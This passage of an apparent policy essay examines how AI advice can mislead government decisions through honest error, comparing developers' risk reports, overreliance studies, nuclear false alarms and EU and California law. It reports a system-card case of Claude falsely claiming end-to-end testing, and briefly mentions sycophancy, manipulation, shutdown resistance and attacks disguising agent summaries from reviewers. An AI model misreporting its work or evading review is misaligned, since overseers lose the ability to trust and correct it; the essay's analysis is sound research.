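Anthropic also argues that governments and other outside customers probably use its models less, and more conservatively, than it does. This may well be right, since Anthropic kept its most capable model for internal use. But even if the risk is smaller than it is inside an AI company, it can still be large for a country that acts on a false briefing.

### Ordinary error needs no aim

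These arguments all concern a model that has goals, or at least behaves as though it does. An assistant can misread "days" as "weeks" without having a consistent tendency, so the strongest of Anthropic's three factors does not protect against this kind of error.

Suppose a ministry requests 10,000 summaries a year and 1% contain a serious factual error. If staff catch 99 of every 100 errors, one still gets through each year. The saboteur in the earlier example had to avoid exposure 200 times, so even a 1% chance of exposure each time would probably stop it. Catching 99% of ordinary errors isn't enough, because exposing one doesn't prevent the next.

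Anthropic has changed its position on whether such errors belong in its assessment:

| Assessment | Government pathway | Honest mistakes | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Included | Named as one possible cause of harm | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Left out, because the model was not on general release | Excluded | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
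| August 2026 | Included | Excluded | Low |

The February report says that harm could come from dangerous goals or from "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but its argument about governments covers only a model that pursues its own interests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April about Claude Mythos Preview, removed this mismatch by stating that it did not cover "honest mistakes" or deliberate misuse.

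The August report defines misalignment more exactly. A model's computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Misreading a table does not count as misalignment under this definition.

The boundary divides the sources of false premises oddly. It includes deliberate deception and can include sycophancy, which the April update mentions alongside deception as behaviour that training might directly reinforce. It mostly excludes hallucinations, outdated sources and careless omissions.

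Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic's June system card gives an example in which Claude said it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it hadn't. The card presents this as a shortcoming compared with human researchers, but an official who relied on such a statement might reasonably call it dishonest.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also organise their assessments around severe harms, but the 2025 versions of their safety frameworks had no separate category for distorted government decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered similar dangers, as well as misalignment and harmful manipulation.

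Google DeepMind therefore came closer to the subject. Its experiments with more than 10,000 people measured whether a model could change their beliefs and actions. But manipulation is deliberate by definition, so a threshold for it doesn't cover honest mistakes, and neither does Anthropic's pathway.

Developers measure how often their models give false or misleading answers under test conditions. OpenAI publishes scores on its own hallucination test, and Anthropic's June system card has separate tests for invented facts, false premises in users' questions and missing context. These tests don't estimate how often a wrong answer would reach a minister, or what would happen if it did.

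Differences between companies may also reflect how much each chooses to publish, so Anthropic's longer list of dangers is not evidence that its models are more dangerous. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about model comparisons and about test material that had leaked into training data.

### Whether risk reports should cover honest error

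There are good reasons to limit these reports to misalignment. A misaligned model could work against the people checking it, so it requires different evidence and safeguards from a model that is merely unreliable. Errors that serve no goal are also less likely to add up to a catastrophe, because their effects vary. And a 186-page report could become useless if it were expanded to cover every way AI might do harm.

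A ministry that uses an AI assistant shares responsibility for the risk. Whether a false figure does damage depends on who checks it, how much time they have and what they are deciding, which the ministry knows better than Anthropic generally can. Anthropic can test a model but can't inspect every ministry that uses it, just as a drug company can't inspect every hospital that prescribes its medicine.

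In the comments on *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, one reader asks whether misinformation is a problem "mostly solved by high-effort googling". The author replies that AI may become involved in a large share of people's thinking, and that people at work have reasons to finish quickly. This seems right for officials with deadlines. Searching the web wouldn't have helped in the grain case, because the correct figure was in the regional reports and the warehouses.

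A more serious objection is that a sloppy AI could do great harm, or even create a misaligned system, without being misaligned itself, a point thezvi cites from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Errors also don't cancel out when many offices rely on the same model and the same outdated source.

On balance, a developer can reasonably leave honest error out of a report on misalignment, as long as readers don't take the resulting "low" rating to cover AI advice in general. Readers could easily make that mistake, because the pathway's title refers to decisions within major governments and the exclusion appears in a definition elsewhere.

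In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic recommends that governments require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering four categories of risk. If lawmakers adopted a list that left out unintentional errors by AI assistants, companies could meet the requirement without estimating how often such errors mislead officials.

Such an estimate could use the August report's formula, with the probability of a serious error in place of the probability of misalignment. Developers could supply error rates for work like summarising regional reports. But only governments have the records needed to estimate the other two quantities, the harm a false figure would do and the share of errors their staff miss.

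## Safeguards against acting on false premises, and how well they work

A ministry can try to stop a false figure when an AI model generates it, when an official reads it on screen, or when an office passes it on. Laws can require developers and users to try. Researchers have tested screen designs fairly thoroughly. The evidence on checks within offices comes mostly from hospitals, intelligence work and nuclear warning, and most of the laws are too new to have a track record.

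### Training models to express doubt

A model that declines to answer can't supply a false premise, and training can make models decline much more often. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, hardly ever declined, and got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong, which is about two-thirds fewer errors. When it did answer, it was still wrong slightly more often than right, so users couldn't assume that its answers to questions this hard were correct, even when they came without a caveat.

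A caveat also has to change what the reader does. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but") had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

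The protection varies by language too. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied heavily on confident answers in all five languages it tested, but relied on hedged answers significantly more in Japanese than in English. It also cites research in which a medium level of stated uncertainty increased trust, perhaps because a source that admits some doubt seems honest. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people read a plain statement as a confident one, so a model can sound sure without claiming to be.

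This works only if the model has some sign that it may be wrong. An assistant that repeats an outdated rule from a web page has no such sign, and would state the rule with full confidence.

Citing sources has had mixed results. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. The dermatologists who used CORA did badly when they thought a source supported its wrong answer. These results are compatible if sources help readers notice when an answer lacks support, but mislead them when a passage is on the right topic and doesn't support the answer.

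### Warnings, confidence displays and deciding first

Some designs make people think before they see the AI's advice or before they can accept it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. One design required a decision before the AI's suggestion appeared, another imposed a 30-second wait, and a third showed the suggestion only on request. Together they reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. If a ministry adopted one, its staff might therefore look for ways around it.

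Making a decision before seeing an AI's advice doesn't necessarily make people better at judging it. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional finding first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step didn't lengthen the task, so its main drawback was the good advice they missed.

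The official in the grain case had no estimate of the reserve to record, and so couldn't decide first in the same way. The official could instead read the reports from the three largest provinces before opening the summary. That would take perhaps half an hour, and "twelve weeks" would then immediately look wrong.

Showing people an AI's confidence can direct their attention to its doubtful answers. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had participants predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Seeing its confidence led them to rely on it more when that confidence was high and less when it was low, but didn't make their predictions more accurate. People need knowledge the AI lacks to do better than it on low-confidence cases, and these participants seem to have had little.

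General warnings lose their effect as people get used to them, and a notice on every answer doesn't help the reader decide which one to check. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computer drug safety alerts. Labels on sponsored books also made little difference to what shoppers chose. Warnings can help in some settings, though, and physicians in the 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1 did benefit from warning cues.

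### Checks inside an organisation

An organisation can start by deciding which questions an assistant may answer. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an AI system's permissions and its means of affecting the world in high-stakes settings. A system that only advises has few of either to remove, so the important factor is where and how it is used, which they call the deployment context. For example, a ministry could let staff use an assistant to draft letters but not to total the grain reserves.

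An independent check is more useful than another reader of the same summary, because reviewers who share a source tend to miss the same errors. But requiring independent checks doesn't ensure that people make them. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses in an Australian children's hospital give medicines, more than 3,500 of which required a check by a second nurse. In over nine cases in ten, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and only about 1% of the checks were independent. Overall, the required checks had no clear association with fewer errors. This isn't evidence against independent checks, since the nurses hardly ever made them, but it does suggest that a rule requiring two signatures will usually produce two signatures without an independent check.

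US intelligence directives require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, state how uncertain they are, and separate evidence from judgement. The lead-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows why such rules are needed. American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. Many documents repeated it, which made it look better supported than it was.

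Applied to AI, such a standard would let analysts use a chatbot's answer to find a source but not cite the answer as one. A report on a ship's cargo would have to cite the line of the manifest that names the components. An analyst who couldn't find that line would have had no report to send, whereas in the spring of 2026 officials went back to the underlying data only after aircraft had taken off. To help in a case like Minab, where the false entry came from an official database, the standard would also have to require the date when someone last observed the site. That date would have shown that the record was years old.

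A short delay before an irreversible step gives a check time to finish. Suppose holding grain ships for a day costs $200,000 and a shortage would cost $500 million. The delay is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.04% chance of preventing the shortage (200,000 ÷ 500,000,000). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes a similar approach for AI agents, in which developers increase oversight as the stakes rise. Staff review a plan before the agent carries it out, and the system flags irreversible actions and its own uncertainty. This approach also suits advice, but a person has to judge which decisions are irreversible.

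**Labels.** A claim that came from an AI could carry a label saying so through every later document. The EU's AI Act now requires developers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. But that mark is lost once an official retypes a figure into a briefing. A useful label would be attached to the claim itself and record how it had been checked, for example "AI summary of regional reports, not compared with warehouses". With such a label, senior officers at West Midlands Police would have known in September that a claim had come from an AI, which their chief constable learned in January.

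However, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. If staff labelled only some AI claims, readers might trust the unlabelled ones more.

### The nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters, the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and a reserve command post showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had loaded a realistic exercise onto a live warning computer. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president wasn't aboard. Officers meanwhile contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and concluded within about six minutes that the attack wasn't real.

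Four command posts received the same warning from one computer, so their agreement did not confirm it. Only the sensors were independent of the error. If the exercise had been fed into the sensors' own data, the error would have been much harder to detect.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Ground radar would detect real missiles only several minutes later. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm without waiting for the radar. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and that the system was too new to trust, though he later said he had been far from certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

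Petrov doubted the warning partly because the system had no track record. An officer would have less reason to doubt an AI that had given sound warnings for years, and Tao's volunteers were most likely to strike when their adviser had never failed. However, Petrov didn't control any weapons, and his superiors could have waited for the radar, so it is uncertain how much his decision affected the risk of war.

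The absence of a nuclear war since then is weak evidence that such checks are reliable. If each serious false alarm has the same independent chance of leading to a launch, two alarms without a launch are compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance as high as 78% per alarm. Ten would still allow 26%. There is also a selection effect, because historians would find a record of survival whether the danger was large or small, since few people would be left to study the record after an all-out war. How officers caught the errors is more informative than the fact that they caught them, and in 1983 the check was one man's judgement.

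### When a human in the loop fails

Many organisations respond to these dangers by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat this as a "panacea". Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

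The most obvious reason human oversight fails is lack of time. Chin and colleagues include reaction time among the things a controller needs, because an action that comes too late controls nothing. A person with 30 seconds per target can press a button but can't find and study a recent satellite image. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* makes the same point about AI companies, where a half-hour delay in monitoring may be too long when an agent acts in seconds. Repetition also weakens oversight. Casper and Mindermann describe "approval fatigue", in which people asked to approve many actions in a row pay less attention to each. They also cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. Those users may be watching for trouble instead of approving every step, which is a reasonable way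 to supervise a coding agent. This is harder to do with written advice, because a false figure looks like a true one.

A reviewer with plenty of time can still fail without other information. An official who sees only the summary can check its grammar and arithmetic but not the reserve. An attacker could exploit this. In work on traps for AI agents cited by Casper and Mindermann, Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks that make an agent's summary look harmless to the person reviewing it.

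The reviewer also needs authority to refuse. The technical ability to do so isn't enough, because refusing an accurate warning may end a career, while approving a false one that everybody else approved probably won't. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found a similar imbalance in AI companies' public safety documents, in which someone has authority to expand an AI system's use but nobody is named as having matching authority to reduce it. Somebody inside the companies may well have that authority, but outsiders can't tell who.

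An organisation can test whether its human reviewers provide real oversight by counting how many recommendations they reject. If they approved all 5,000 recommendations in a year, either the system was nearly perfect or nobody was checking. The organisation could find out which by planting known errors among the recommendations, as the researchers in Pakistan did with their physicians.

### European law

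The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the amended text, providers must supply high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, "remain aware" of this tendency, and disregard or reverse the output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive that rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match there could lead to someone being wrongly detained.

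Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it days before that date. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), most systems on the market before those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

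Even in 2028 the article will leave much of the risk from false premises unaddressed. The Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and a general assistant that summarises grain reports probably isn't high-risk under its list of uses. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls mainly on the provider, although the causes include how an office has arranged the work, which the provider doesn't control. Awareness is also difficult to enforce, and the trial in Pakistan suggests that knowing about a bias doesn't remove it.

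The same amendment weakened a related duty. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they must now take measures to support that understanding, though the people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation and deception has applied since February 2025. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban covers manipulative techniques even when nobody intended to manipulate, which helps when the manipulation results from a model's training. But the conditions for a breach are strict, and it would be hard to call one misread number a technique.

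The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, comes closest to addressing decision-makers. The research centre CSET explains that the code is voluntary and gives developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code defines as a "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do. The targets may be whole populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", so the definition would cover a model that slanted a minister's briefings in pursuit of an aim.

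It fits honest error badly, because misreading a table isn't strategic. The code lists hallucination and unreliable performance as possible sources of risk, so signatories have to consider them, along with the number of people who use a model. But the code covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and getting a number wrong hardly qualifies, so a developer could reasonably argue that the code doesn't cover ordinary error.

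### Company thresholds and California's SB 53

Google DeepMind's safety rules include a threshold for manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory and says that its persuasion experiments underlie its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and covers misalignment separately, so the threshold concerns people who use a model to mislead others.

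California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

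This definition mostly excludes harm done through deceived people. It does include theft "by false pretense", so it would cover an unsupervised AI that defrauded investors of $2 billion. If an official approved exports because of a model's false summary and hundreds of people starved, the deaths would pass the threshold, but the model would have done none of the three things the definition lists. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Stix and colleagues note that developers must report loss-of-control incidents, but the law limits these to loss of control over a model, which would not include a ministry acting on a wrong number.

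### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons and of the actions critical to informing those decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements, and other countries have no way to check whether anyone is following them.

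The commitments address the important danger of an automatic launch, but they still allow AI to analyse warnings and advise. In Tao's experiment, a person made every decision, yet a false AI warning still led to more first strikes. A promise to give the president the data from the warning sensors separately from the AI's assessment would address that problem more directly. Governments would find it hard to prove to one another that they were keeping this promise, since verification would mean opening their command systems to rivals.

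### The cost of too much friction

Every check also slows down or discourages the use of good advice, which is usually more common than bad advice. In the CORA results, for example, physicians switched from a wrong answer to CORA's correct one 110 times, and from a correct answer to its wrong one 17 times. The table shows how two hypothetical warnings would have changed those numbers.

| | Corrections gained | Right answers lost | Net gain |
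|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 110 | 17 | 93 |
| A warning that halves all changes of mind | 55 | 8.5 | 46.5 |
| A warning that halves only the harmful ones | 110 | 8.5 | 101.5 |

A warning that made physicians warier of all advice, good and bad, would keep them from abandoning eight or nine right answers but would also prevent them from correcting 55 wrong ones. It would be worthwhile only if following bad advice did at least six and a half times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

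Safeguards that delay action can also lead to deaths. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied an AI that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in five American hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers didn't assign delays at random, so busier wards or harder cases may explain part of the difference. Still, requiring a second opinion on every alert would have slowed treatment for the patients for whom delay was most dangerous.

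In a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly unavoidable block on prescribing two drugs that interact dangerously. Clinicians responded as the designers wanted to 57% of alerts with the block, compared with 14% without it. The block worked far better than a warning people could ignore, but because it was so hard to override, it also did harm when the warning was wrong. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

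The balance depends on how much harm each mistake would do and whether anyone can undo it. A sepsis alert calls for fast treatment with modest risks, so a hospital can let clinicians act first and review later. Firing on a ship or releasing a country's grain can do serious harm that is hard to reverse, so review should come first unless waiting is itself dangerous. A commander facing a real missile may have no time to consult a second source unless the military has connected it before the crisis, as the American military had with its sensors in 1979.
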